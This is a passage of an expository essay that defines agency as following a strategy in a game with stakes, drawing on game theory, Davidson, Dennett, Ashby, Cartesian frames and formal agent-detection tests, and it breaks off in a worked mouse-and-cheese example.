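# Defining Agency by Strategies and Stakes, and Whether Machines Meet the Definition

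## Games, strategies, stakes and the idea of an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. It adds that, in a very broad sense, agents are almost everywhere, since anything that causes a change can count as acting. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and lawyers all want a narrower definition, but they narrow it in different ways. One such definition considers only what a system does, and counts as an agent anything that follows a strategy in a situation where it can win or lose. This definition isn't limited to human beings, and a chess program may well meet it. Its vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

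### The parts of a game

In a simple game, two people take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last match wins. The two people are the players. A player is whatever occupies a position in a game and makes moves from it, and it need not have a mind. Taking one match is a move. An outcome is a way the game can end, and a payoff is the value that the game's description assigns to an outcome for a player, such as 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The stakes are what a player gains or loses by the outcome.

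A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every situation the player can face. "Always take one" is a strategy, though a poor one. The player who goes first can do better by taking one match, which leaves nine, and then taking two whenever the opponent takes one and one whenever the opponent takes two. Each pair of moves removes three matches, so the pile shrinks from nine to six to three to zero, and the first player takes the last match. This is a winning strategy because it secures the win whatever the opponent does. A person could follow it from written instructions without knowing why it works.

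The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by the same parts: two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. Every player must have at least two strategies.

In the game with the matches, both players see everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a harder example in which they do not. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third carries a 20% chance of death from cobras. A hunter with a gun waits at one of the bridges, and neither knows which bridge the other has picked. If they pick the same one, the fugitive dies. The hunter can repeat any reasoning that leads the fugitive to a particular bridge and wait for him there.

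He can escape the circle by choosing a bridge at random, with suitable probabilities. His strategy is still a rule, but it now gives the probability of taking each bridge. If his payoff is his probability of survival, it is 1, 0.9 or 0.8 at the three bridges when the hunter is elsewhere. Suppose he picks the bridges with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. A hunter at the first bridge then reduces his chance of survival by p₁, a hunter at the second by 0.9p₂, and a hunter at the third by 0.8p₃. She will choose the bridge with the largest reduction, so he does best to make all three equal. The probabilities are then roughly 30%, 33% and 37%, and he survives about 60% of the time wherever she stands.

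### Players without an inner life

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944. On the reading that became standard in the following decade, a game theorist doesn't need to know anything about a player's inner life. Earlier economists, influenced by Jeremy Bentham, had thought of utility (the quantity that payoffs express) as a measure of psychological satisfaction. Paul Samuelson removed the psychology from the definition in 1938, and since then an agent's utility has been whatever its behaviour consistently tends to make more probable.

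The definition is circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. An economic agent is anything that can be accurately described as maximising a utility function, and a utility function is what an economic agent maximises. Theorists who accept the circularity do so because they want the same mathematics to cover "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country". They define choice just as broadly. An agent chooses an action if it takes that action when another was available, and its disposition to do so may come from conscious calculation, natural selection, or a market that drove out firms that behaved otherwise.

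Some game theorists go further and use the theory to explain how people actually reason. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025) surveys a branch of the field that studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality bear on their choices. Game theory can therefore include beliefs, but it does not need an account of what it is like to have one.

### The standard view of action

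Philosophers of action usually start from the mind. The view most of them treat as standard goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), and it has two layers that are easily confused.

Anscombe and Davidson share the first layer, which says that intentional action is the basic case and that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Suppose you turn on the light intentionally and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. On their view, this is one event with two descriptions, and it is your action because it was "intentional under some description", a phrase of Davidson's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Your reason consists of a desire to see the room and a belief that the switch would help.

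The second layer is Davidson's claim that the desire and the belief cause the movement, and explain it by causing it. Anscombe did not accept this, and another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the critics who think an account of action cannot be built from simpler components. The causal theory also requires the desire and the belief to cause the movement in the right way, as Davidson's own example shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the same movement they gave him a reason to make, but the slip was not something he did.

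On the causal theory, an agent is a being organised so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. Most defenders of the theory add that these states must really exist inside the agent and represent the world. Davidson himself thought only creatures with language have them.

### Agents by function

Computer scientists use a much less demanding definition of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook introduced many of them to the field, write that an agent is "just something that acts". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes this line to distinguish it from the legal sense, in which an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Russell and Norvig's fuller definition, as *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) reports it, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting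 on it through effectors. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) reproduces their definition of a rational agent, which selects, for every possible sequence of perceptions, the action that it should expect to maximise its performance measure, given the evidence and its built-in knowledge. The rule that maps perceptions to actions is effectively a strategy, and the performance measure serves as a payoff.

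These definitions are functional, meaning that they depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of or what it feels. Newer ones tend to add conditions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires that a system generate actions, have a model of their outcomes, and adapt. The idea behind these conditions comes from Kenton and colleagues (2023), who define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit also began with a general definition of an agent when they asked whether an organised group can be responsible for what it does. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that their standard example of an agent is a simple robot and that many AI systems would seem to meet this definition immediately.

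In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They draw no line between agents and non-agents. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef has these capacities only to a low degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to agency. A grain of sand in a current may follow a similar path to the larva's, but nothing in the grain organises its movement around a task.

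### The intentional stance

Can something so simple have the beliefs and desires that the standard view requires? In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett answers by looking at three ways people predict behaviour. From the physical stance, they reason from a thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, they assume the thing will do what its makers built it to do, so almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, they treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

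A chess computer shows why the method is useful. Its opponent cannot follow the electronics but can predict that the machine will leave the knight alone because it knows that taking it would lose it a rook. In a typical position many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so assuming that the machine is rational rules out most moves even when it does not identify a single one. The method also applies, in a small way, to a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the explanation that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it.

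Dennett sees that this could let anything count as having beliefs and desires. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. Attributing them adds no predictive power, so Dennett excludes the lectern.

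If the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior well, Dennett concludes that the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but he holds that how well it works is a fact, so belief is not a matter of taste. He imagines Martian physicists who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order. They would miss a real pattern if they never noticed that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

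Dennett also grants that a thermostat is a degenerate case. One might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but these have so little to do with heat in particular that an engineer could wire the same device to a water tank. As it gains eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it fits fewer other roles, until it becomes natural to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thus treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree, though a large one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, later expressed the contrast between stances mathematically.

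The choice of approach matters a good deal for AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems on Dennett's approach, but if agency requires real inner states that represent the world, it is far from obvious that such systems have them.

### The game-theoretic definition

Put together, these traditions suggest a definition that is simpler than most of its sources: to be an agent is to follow a strategy in a game with defined stakes. Game theory supplies the player, the strategy and the payoff, Russell and Norvig the loop of perception and action, and Dennett the refusal to demand a further fact behind a pattern of behaviour that works. In its strongest form the definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A system is an agent if and only if there is a game in which

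1. it occupies a position with at least two possible moves;
2. its moves follow a rule that covers the situations it can face from that position;
3. the outcome depends in part on its moves, and the game attaches payoffs to the outcomes for that position.

The rule need not be a good one, so someone who always takes one match plays badly but is still a player. "Game" also has a wider sense here than in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a game requires at least one agent who must anticipate the responses of others. A traveller who faces only rocks and cobras has no opponent to anticipate, so the encyclopedia treats the crossing as an ordinary decision problem. Under the game-theoretic definition, the traveller is playing a game against the environment.

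A chess program meets all three conditions, and so does a thermostat once someone has decided which temperature counts as success. The lectern fails the first condition because it can do only one thing. The conditions don't require consciousness, life or understanding, and philosophers have devised thought experiments to show that the definition is therefore incomplete. Mathematicians have stricter versions of the idea, such as the one in *Bayesian open games* (2019), which identifies an agent by its set of strategies.

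### Assigned stakes and own stakes

The third condition requires stakes but leaves open whose they are. The match player and the fugitive can both score 1 or 0, and the table gives a loss the same 0 whether it ends a game, as it does for the match player, or kills the player, as it does for the fugitive.

Assigned stakes are set by someone or something outside the system, whether a designer, a trainer, a user or a rule book. Own stakes hold for the system itself, for instance because its continued existence depends on the outcome. A chess program plays for assigned stakes, since the rules of chess determine what counts as losing and a finished program runs exactly as before after a loss. Chai and Railton observe that the goals of present AI systems mostly come from people, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. They do not think agency requires goals to be given by others,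 since humans and other natural agents form and revise their own ends.

Some definitions require an agent to have stakes of its own. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, whom *Governing AI Agents* also quotes, require an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, go further and require even a minimal agent to have a body that maintains itself through its metabolism. On this account, bacteria qualify as agents because they have an intrinsic goal of continuing to exist, while artificial systems do not qualify.

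An agent's own stakes can also be assigned by someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of armies, which for most of history executed deserters. The commander set the penalty, but the soldier's own life was at stake. Where stakes come from is therefore a separate question from who bears them, and the game-theoretic definition, in its strongest form, does not depend on either.

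### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is not necessarily a moral agent or a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. A healthy adult is both. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, since nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

Calling a chess program an agent in the game-theoretic sense means that it follows a strategy for defined stakes. It leaves open whether anyone may blame the program or owes it anything. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* treats algorithmic systems as agents and humans as their principals, but explicitly denies that this shifts any moral responsibility from the humans to the systems.

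## Formal theory: an agent as the holder of a strategy in a game

The game-theoretic definition of an agent as a system that follows a strategy in a game with defined stakes can be read in three ways. It might require only that the system occupy a player's position, or also that its strategy respond to the stakes, or even that its strategy guarantee a win. A game smaller than the one with ten matches is enough to distinguish these readings. Two players start with five counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

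### Five counters and two rules

As with the ten matches, the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three, which from five counters means taking two. Working back from the end of the game shows why. A player who faces one or two counters takes them all and wins. Three is a losing position because any move leaves one or two. A player who faces four or five can win by leaving three.

Suppose the players now reverse the rule, so that whoever takes the last counter loses. A single counter is a lost position, because the player has to take it. A player who faces two or three can win by leaving one. Four is lost, since every move from it leaves two or three. The right first move from five is therefore now to take one, which leaves four.

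| Counters on the table | Take, if the last taker wins | Take, if the last taker loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (lost either way) |
| 3 | 1 (lost either way) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (lost) |

Each column gives a complete strategy in five lines, including moves from lost positions, where no move can force a win against a flawless opponent. The counters, the moves and the order of play are the same under both rules. The opening move changes because the payoffs differ.

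A player has no choice with one counter left, but has two possible moves with two, three, four or five left, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. For the player who goes first, four of them guarantee taking the last counter. In all four, the player takes two counters when five or two are left. They differ only in the moves planned for four and three, which never come up on this player's turn. Two other strategies guarantee that the opponent takes the last counter. With the remaining ten, the result depends on how the opponent plays.

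### Three readings of the definition

A device that always takes one counter occupies a player's position and meets all three conditions of the definition, but the payoffs don't influence anything it does. When the players reverse the rule so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the device still takes one. This happens to be the right opening move in the reversed game. When three counters remain, however, it takes one again, and an opponent who also takes one each time leaves it with the last counter.

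If the device is given a switch with a setting for each rule, and is wired to use the matching column of the table, its strategy responds to the stakes. This stricter reading is closer to what people usually mean by acting for a goal, and the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues is a version of it. But it depends on how one separates the situation from the stakes. Someone could count the switch setting as part of the situation, like the number of counters, and the device would then follow a single fixed rule with ten lines instead of five.

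Changing the rules would reveal more, for instance by making the winner whoever ends up with an odd number of counters. Unlike a device that works out its moves from the payoffs, one that merely stores two columns could not adapt to this change, which is part of what bothers philosophers about lookup tables.

The most demanding reading requires an agent to have a winning strategy. It fails as a definition because losers are agents too. When the last taker wins, the player who goes first from five counters has a winning strategy, so the second player has none and would not be an agent, even if they played flawlessly. If the first player then blundered by taking only one counter, the second player would face four, have a winning strategy, and become an agent in the middle of the game without having done anything. In the story of the fugitive at the river, neither the fugitive nor the hunter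 can be sure of winning, so neither would be an agent. A winning strategy also exists for any player in a winning position, including the device that always takes one counter and so never uses the strategy.

A strategy also can't be an agent, because it is a mathematical function, a set of pairs such as (5, 2) and (4, 1) that matches each situation with a move. Something has to detect how many counters are left, look up the move and carry it out. A child with the pairs written on a card could do this, and so could a machine with a scale and an arm, and both would be following the same strategy. In evolutionary games, organisms inherit their strategies.

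Following a strategy also involves having moves for positions that never come up. A first player who opens by taking two counters never faces three or four counters, so an observer who watches only those games cannot find out what the player would do in those positions.

### Regulation as a game against disturbances

The opponent in a game need not be a person, or even a single thing. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used this idea in cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in machines and organisms. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game between two players, D and R, who can both see a table of outcomes. D picks a row, then R, knowing the row, picks a column. R wins if the outcome where they cross is the target. R's strategy must specify exactly one reply to each possible move of D, "win or lose".

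D stands for disturbances and R for a regulator. If R does nothing, disturbances from the outside world may push essential variables, such as an animal's blood volume, out of their proper range. The table stands for everything the regulator has to take for granted about how the world works.

A thermostat is a small example. Suppose a room should be at 20°C, the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and the thermostat can heat, switch off or cool. The entries are the resulting temperatures.

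| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 16° | 12° |
| Mild | 24° | 20° | 16° |
| Hot | 28° | 24° | 20° |

The winning strategy is to heat in cold weather, switch off in mild weather and cool in hot weather, which gives 20°C every time. An ordinary heating thermostat cannot cool, so the best it can do is 20°C in cold and mild weather and 24°C in hot weather, which leaves two possible temperatures. A thermostat stuck on "heat" leaves three, one for each kind of weather.

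Ashby proved a general limit of this kind, which he called the law of requisite variety. It holds on the condition that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, as is true of the thermostat's table. If there are r disturbances and c responses, then any strategy leaves at least r/c different outcomes. To get the same outcome in the next row, R has to change column, and after c rows it has used every column once. The row after that must bring in a new outcome. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least three outcomes. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

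V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

The law gives a lower bound on the number of outcomes, and R often cannot reach it. In Ashby's own example, with nine rows and three columns, the best strategy leaves five outcomes. One outcome can cover three rows, and two others can cover two rows each. The remaining two rows share no outcome with any other row, so each adds one more.

The condition on the columns excludes cases in which different disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, one response can produce it for up to k disturbances, and the floor falls to r/(kc). Ashby's example of a purely passive defence is a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. His opposite example is a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent closely and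 parry each attack. Both protect the same kind of variable, but a shell has only one move, so it fails the first condition of the game-theoretic definition, as the lectern did.

A regulator also needs information. Ashby concludes that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A thermostat with all three settings but no thermometer would have to use the same setting in all weather, so it would do no better than one stuck on that setting.

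R can be almost anything. In Ashby's exercises it is a butler who has to find a drink for an unknown guest, a driver in a skid, or an insect that has to detect ten separate dangers through its optic nerve. He stresses that the law concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table and doesn't depend on the properties of matter, so no invention could overthrow it. He discusses the machinery that could carry out such strategies in a separate chapter, keeping a strategy distinct from a system that follows it.

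Ashby's game has stakes, but it does not distinguish an agent's own stakes from assigned ones. Ashby uses one symbol for all acceptable outcomes, which are those that are "compatible with the organism's life, or are unobjectionable". The first description fits an animal, which dies if its essential variables leave their range, and the second fits a water-bath, whose temperature matters only to its owner. Even when the stakes are an animal's survival, someone has to say what counts as losing, although the animal bears the loss. Ashby defines a mouse's survival of an encounter with a cat as staying within a certain set of states, and writes that "we decide" which states those are for practical convenience.

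### Ability as a winning strategy

A winning strategy gives an exact meaning to the claim that an agent *can* do something, although having one does not define an agent. Logicians built formal languages on this idea around 2000. In Marc Pauly's coalition logic, a group of players can bring about a result at the next step if its members have a joint choice of moves that produces the result whatever everyone else chooses. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed, extends this to the whole course of play. In this logic, a group can bring about a result if its members have strategies that eventually produce it, or keep it true throughout, whatever the others do.

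If there are five counters and the last taker wins, the first player can leave three counters after the first move and can bring about a win. The second player cannot bring about a win alone, but the two players can cooperate to bring about a win for either of them.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters here. For every bridge where the hunter might wait, there is another that avoids her, but there is no single bridge that avoids her for every place she might wait, so the fugitive is not able to avoid her in this sense. R is better off in Ashby's game because it sees D's move before choosing, so its strategy can give a different reply to each disturbance.

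Both logics start from a given list of players and describe what each player or group can achieve. A player who can guarantee nothing of interest is still on the list, so these logics do not support the idea that an agent must have a winning strategy. They also treat ability as all or nothing, whereas the fugitive can guarantee only a 60% chance of survival. Probabilities require a measure with degrees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes quantitative measures of agency and intention for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. These measures are meant to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

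### Cartesian frames

Who the players are depends partly on how we describe the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) formalize this in *Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that combines an option a with a state e to give a possible world, a·e. One can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. Each frame divides the world into an agent and everything else, and the same world can be divided in many ways.

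Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, defines what an agent can ensure. If W is the set of possible worlds, then

Ensure = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that, for every e ∈ E, a·e ∈ S}.

The agent can ensure S if at least one row of the table lies entirely within S. It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S, and it controls S if it can do both. As in the logics of ability, "there is" comes before "for every".

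Garrabrant's post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of someone who chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. This person controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether the umbrella matches the weather. If they can look outside first, they gain two options, carrying it only in rain or only in sunshine, and so also control whether it matches the weather. If a meteor might strike before they are born, they control nothing, because no option guarantees an umbrella in a world where they never existed. They can still ensure that they have an umbrella *if* there is no meteor.

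In the counter game, let the rows be the first player's sixteen strategies, the columns the second player's sixteen, and each entry the player who takes the last counter. Four rows contain only the first player and two contain only the second, so the first player controls who takes the last counter. The two rows containing only the second player guarantee the first player a loss under the original rule and a win when the last taker loses. The table is the same under both rules, and the stakes determine only which rows are worth having. The second player can ensure only that someone takes the last counter.

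A Cartesian frame thus describes a player's position without any payoffs. The *Introduction* says that frames "aren't about utilities or game-theoretic rationality", and that they do not describe what an agent does or should do. One can add payoffs later, as Garrabrant and his co-authors do in their example of a driver. The seaside road is worth 1 to the driver in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather. The driver can then ensure a value of 5 but not 6. Adding a country road worth 6 in any weather lets the driver ensure 6.

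Frames are also more permissive than the game-theoretic definition. An agent with a single option still has a frame, though it controls nothing. It even counts as able to "observe" everything. Observing a fact means being able to combine any two options into a policy that follows one if the fact holds and the other if it does not, and with a single option the only such policy is the option itself. Treating the rule of the device that always takes one counter as fixed gives the device a frame of this kind. Treating its position as open to any strategy gives it the same sixteen rows as any other first player.

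Every frame also has a dual, in which the agent and the environment change places. In the game with the counters, the swap only shows the game from the other side, but in the umbrella example it makes the weather the agent and the person its environment. This is mathematically valid, though Garrabrant finds it a bit weird to give an environment a utility function. A frame therefore doesn't determine which of its two sides is really an agent, so someone has to decide that on other grounds.

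In a wider sense, a frame is any set of prior choices on which the judgment that a system is an agent depends. These include where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe it and which goals are allowed. A Cartesian frame fixes the boundary and the level of description but leaves the goals open.

The boundary can also divide a single player. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a corporation as one agent whose sales department, and each person in it, is a *subagent*. Suppose Ann and Ben share the first player's position, with Ann making the opening move and Ben making the rest. Together they can ensure that they take the last counter. Ann can't ensure this alone, because after she takes two and the opponent takes one, Ben might take only one of the two that remain. Ben can't either, because Ann might open by taking one. From Ann's point of view, Ben's choices are part of the environment.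 Counting the team rather than one member as "the player" therefore changes what the player can ensure, even though the same people make the same moves.

### Agents in open games

Another branch of the mathematics brings the payoffs back. Open games are components that mathematicians can join together to build larger games. In *Bayesian open games*, an agent is a component that receives an observation, such as the number of counters, and chooses an action. A strategy is any function from observations to actions, and the agent has all of them available. The rest of the game supplies a context, which consists of an actual observation x and a function k that gives the outcome of each action. The agent then accepts some strategies and rejects others. A utility-maximising agent accepts the set

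ε(x, k) = {σ : σ(x) ∈ arg max k},

which means every strategy σ whose action at x has the highest payoff.

Suppose there are five counters, the last taker wins, and both players will play perfectly after the opening move. Then k gives 1 for taking two and 0 for taking one, so the agent accepts strategies that take two. If the last taker loses instead, the two values swap and the agent accepts strategies that take one. This defines responding to the stakes exactly, but it is quite a weak requirement, because the agent accepts any strategy with the right move at five counters, whatever the strategy would do with four or two left.

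The general definition of an agent in *Bayesian open games* is weaker still. It lets an agent select strategies in any way, so an agent could ignore the payoffs and accept only "always take one" in every context. The paper contrasts agents with "computations", components that have a single strategy and make no choice. An agent that accepts only "always take one" would make the same moves in every game as a computation with that strategy. They differ only in which alternatives were available to them in the model, which someone watching them play cannot see.

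These models also leave out how an agent reaches its selection. Capucci (2022), in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, divides a game into an arena, which determines how play unfolds, and the players who make decisions in it. He observes that in existing open games, the analysis of what would have happened if a player had chosen differently takes place outside the system. In the game with the counters, a mathematician compares the results of taking one counter and taking two, and the model contains only the answer.

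Capucci moves the comparison into the model by sending each player feedback about its alternatives. If a player has chosen ȳ, one form of this feedback is the regret

u(y) − u(ȳ)

for every other choice y, where u is the payoff and the other players' strategies stay the same. A first player who opens by taking one counter, and then loses to a perfect opponent, has a regret of 1 for not having taken two. Under the reversed rule the same opening wins, and the regret is −1. Capucci based this construction on machine-learning systems trained by gradients, which receive information about how small changes to their parameters would affect their errors. In both cases the system has a current state, and the feedback it receives is a valuation of the ways in which that state could change.

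## Formal tests: telling a player from a mechanism by its behaviour

Whoever writes down a game decides which positions belong to players, but someone who comes across an unfamiliar machine has to find out whether it is a player. Watching it move may not be enough, because a ball rolling down a slope and a dog running down it can follow the same path. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for telling a player from a mechanism, but they disagree about what should count as evidence, and therefore about whether thermostats, lookup tables and trained neural networks are players.

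### Devices and goal-seekers

Orseau and colleagues start from the fact that one can describe any system as either a device or an agent. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal, from which one can work out the outputs that would serve it. For a falling stone, the device description works better, because Newton's laws give the whole parabola, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path curves. The agent description works better for AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes Go moves directly from the board. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it takes only a few words to say that it wants to win at Go.

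Their test expresses this comparison as a probability. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it reacts to its context, meaning its last move and whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall or one of the four balloons. There are 24 possible contexts, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rules that assign one move to each context. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes.

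The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so each kind of description becomes a mixture, a weighted average over all the possibilities. The device mixture gives a series of moves the probability

M_d = ∏ 3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

The product runs over the contexts, n is the number of times a context came up, and n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of times the triangle responded to it with each of the four moves. In a new context, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all n times a context came up, the probability of that move rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4).

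For a single goal u, suppose that b of the triangle's T moves are the single best move at that point. The average over all error rates from 0 to 1 is

π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, b)] × (1/3)^(T − b)

where C(T, b) is the number of ways to choose b moves out of T, and the last factor divides each mistake among the three moves that are not best. When several moves tie for best, the triangle picks one of them at random, so each such move adds a factor of one over their number. The agent mixture M_g is the average of π_u over the four goals. If both kinds of description start with a probability of 1/2, Bayes' rule gives

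P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

### Ten moves toward a balloon

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, and each is the single best move for reaching the red balloon and a mistake for reaching any other. For the red balloon, T and b are both 10, so π_u is 1/11. The red balloon has a weight of one quarter, so it contributes 1/44 to the agent mixture. The other three balloons add a negligible amount.

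The device mixture depends on the contexts. If the triangle met ten different ones, each move had a probability of 1/4, and the series has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/1,048,576) ≈ 0.99996.

If it met the same context ten times, for instance by moving right through empty cells, the device mixture gives 3! · 10!/13! = 1/286. The probability that it is an agent falls to 286/330, or about 0.87. (The case with ten contexts is somewhat idealised. Away from the balloons there are only eight, because the cell ahead is either a wall or empty.)

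The agent mixture gives 1/44 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the device mixture. To get a high probability of agency, a system must therefore reach its goal efficiently and by a route that simple reflexes would be unlikely to produce.

A probability of 0.87 still seems high for something that moved in a straight line, and it results from how the mixtures learn. After n best moves, the agent mixture gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), because it only has to learn how often the triangle makes mistakes. The device mixture gives it (n + 1)/(n + 4), because it has to learn which of four moves the context produces. The odds in favour of an agent are (n + 2)(n + 3)/24, which is 6.5 for ten moves and about 438 for a hundred. The test would therefore give a ball that happened to roll straight toward a balloon a higher probability of being an agent the further it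 rolled.

A zigzag across open ground gives the opposite result. Suppose the triangle alternates between right and up toward a distant balloon, and both moves are equally good each time. The goal does not predict which move it makes, so the path's likelihood under the agent hypothesis falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, to 1/45,056. Two reflexes, "after right, go up" and "after up, go right", explain the whole path, and the device mixture gives the path a likelihood of (1/56)², or 1/3,136. Counting only the balloon that the triangle is heading for, the probability that it is an agent is about 0.07, even though it wastes no moves.

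### Results from the grid

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along six kinds of path and computed both likelihoods. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they report.

| Path | More probable description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
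| Following the walls | Device | 110 billion to 1 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

For the path along the walls, the paper also prints a smaller gap that does not match its own likelihoods, but even that gap favours a device by about 30 million to 1. A reflex to turn when facing a wall accounts for everything the triangle did. The triangle could also be described as wanting to avoid walls, but the only goals under consideration are the four balloons.

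The slow route to the blue balloon shows that an agent can be inefficient. A device would have been unlikely to reach the balloon, and the 30 extra steps did not outweigh that evidence. Neither goal alone explains the path on which the triangle changes goal. If the model assumes the same goal throughout, a device is the better description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the triangle switch goals in the model, with a probability that declines over time.

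Neither description fits the random moves well. The sequence is about 20 times as probable under a fair four-sided die as under the device mixture, and about 240 times as probable as under the agent mixture. The 92% probability of a device means only that the device description fits less badly than the agent description.

The result also depends on how the observer weighs simplicity. In a more ambitious version of the test, the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would again separate devices from agents, since planning is slow. But the agent description would escape that penalty, and the test may then start to classify everything as an agent. Orseau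 and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). This choice is reasonable, but the triangle's behaviour doesn't dictate it, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

### Changing the world to see what the system does

On the causal definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues developed this idea into a test in *Discovering Agents* (2022), partly because they saw two faults in the comparison of devices and goals. First, very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. In the grid, if each balloon requires a different first move, any single move has a probability of 1/4 under both mixtures and leaves the odds unchanged. Second, the comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it can classify an accident as purposeful. A rock may be the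 right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the other side. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it 0.3. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, going left becomes the better choice. The same is true if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three quarters of the time.

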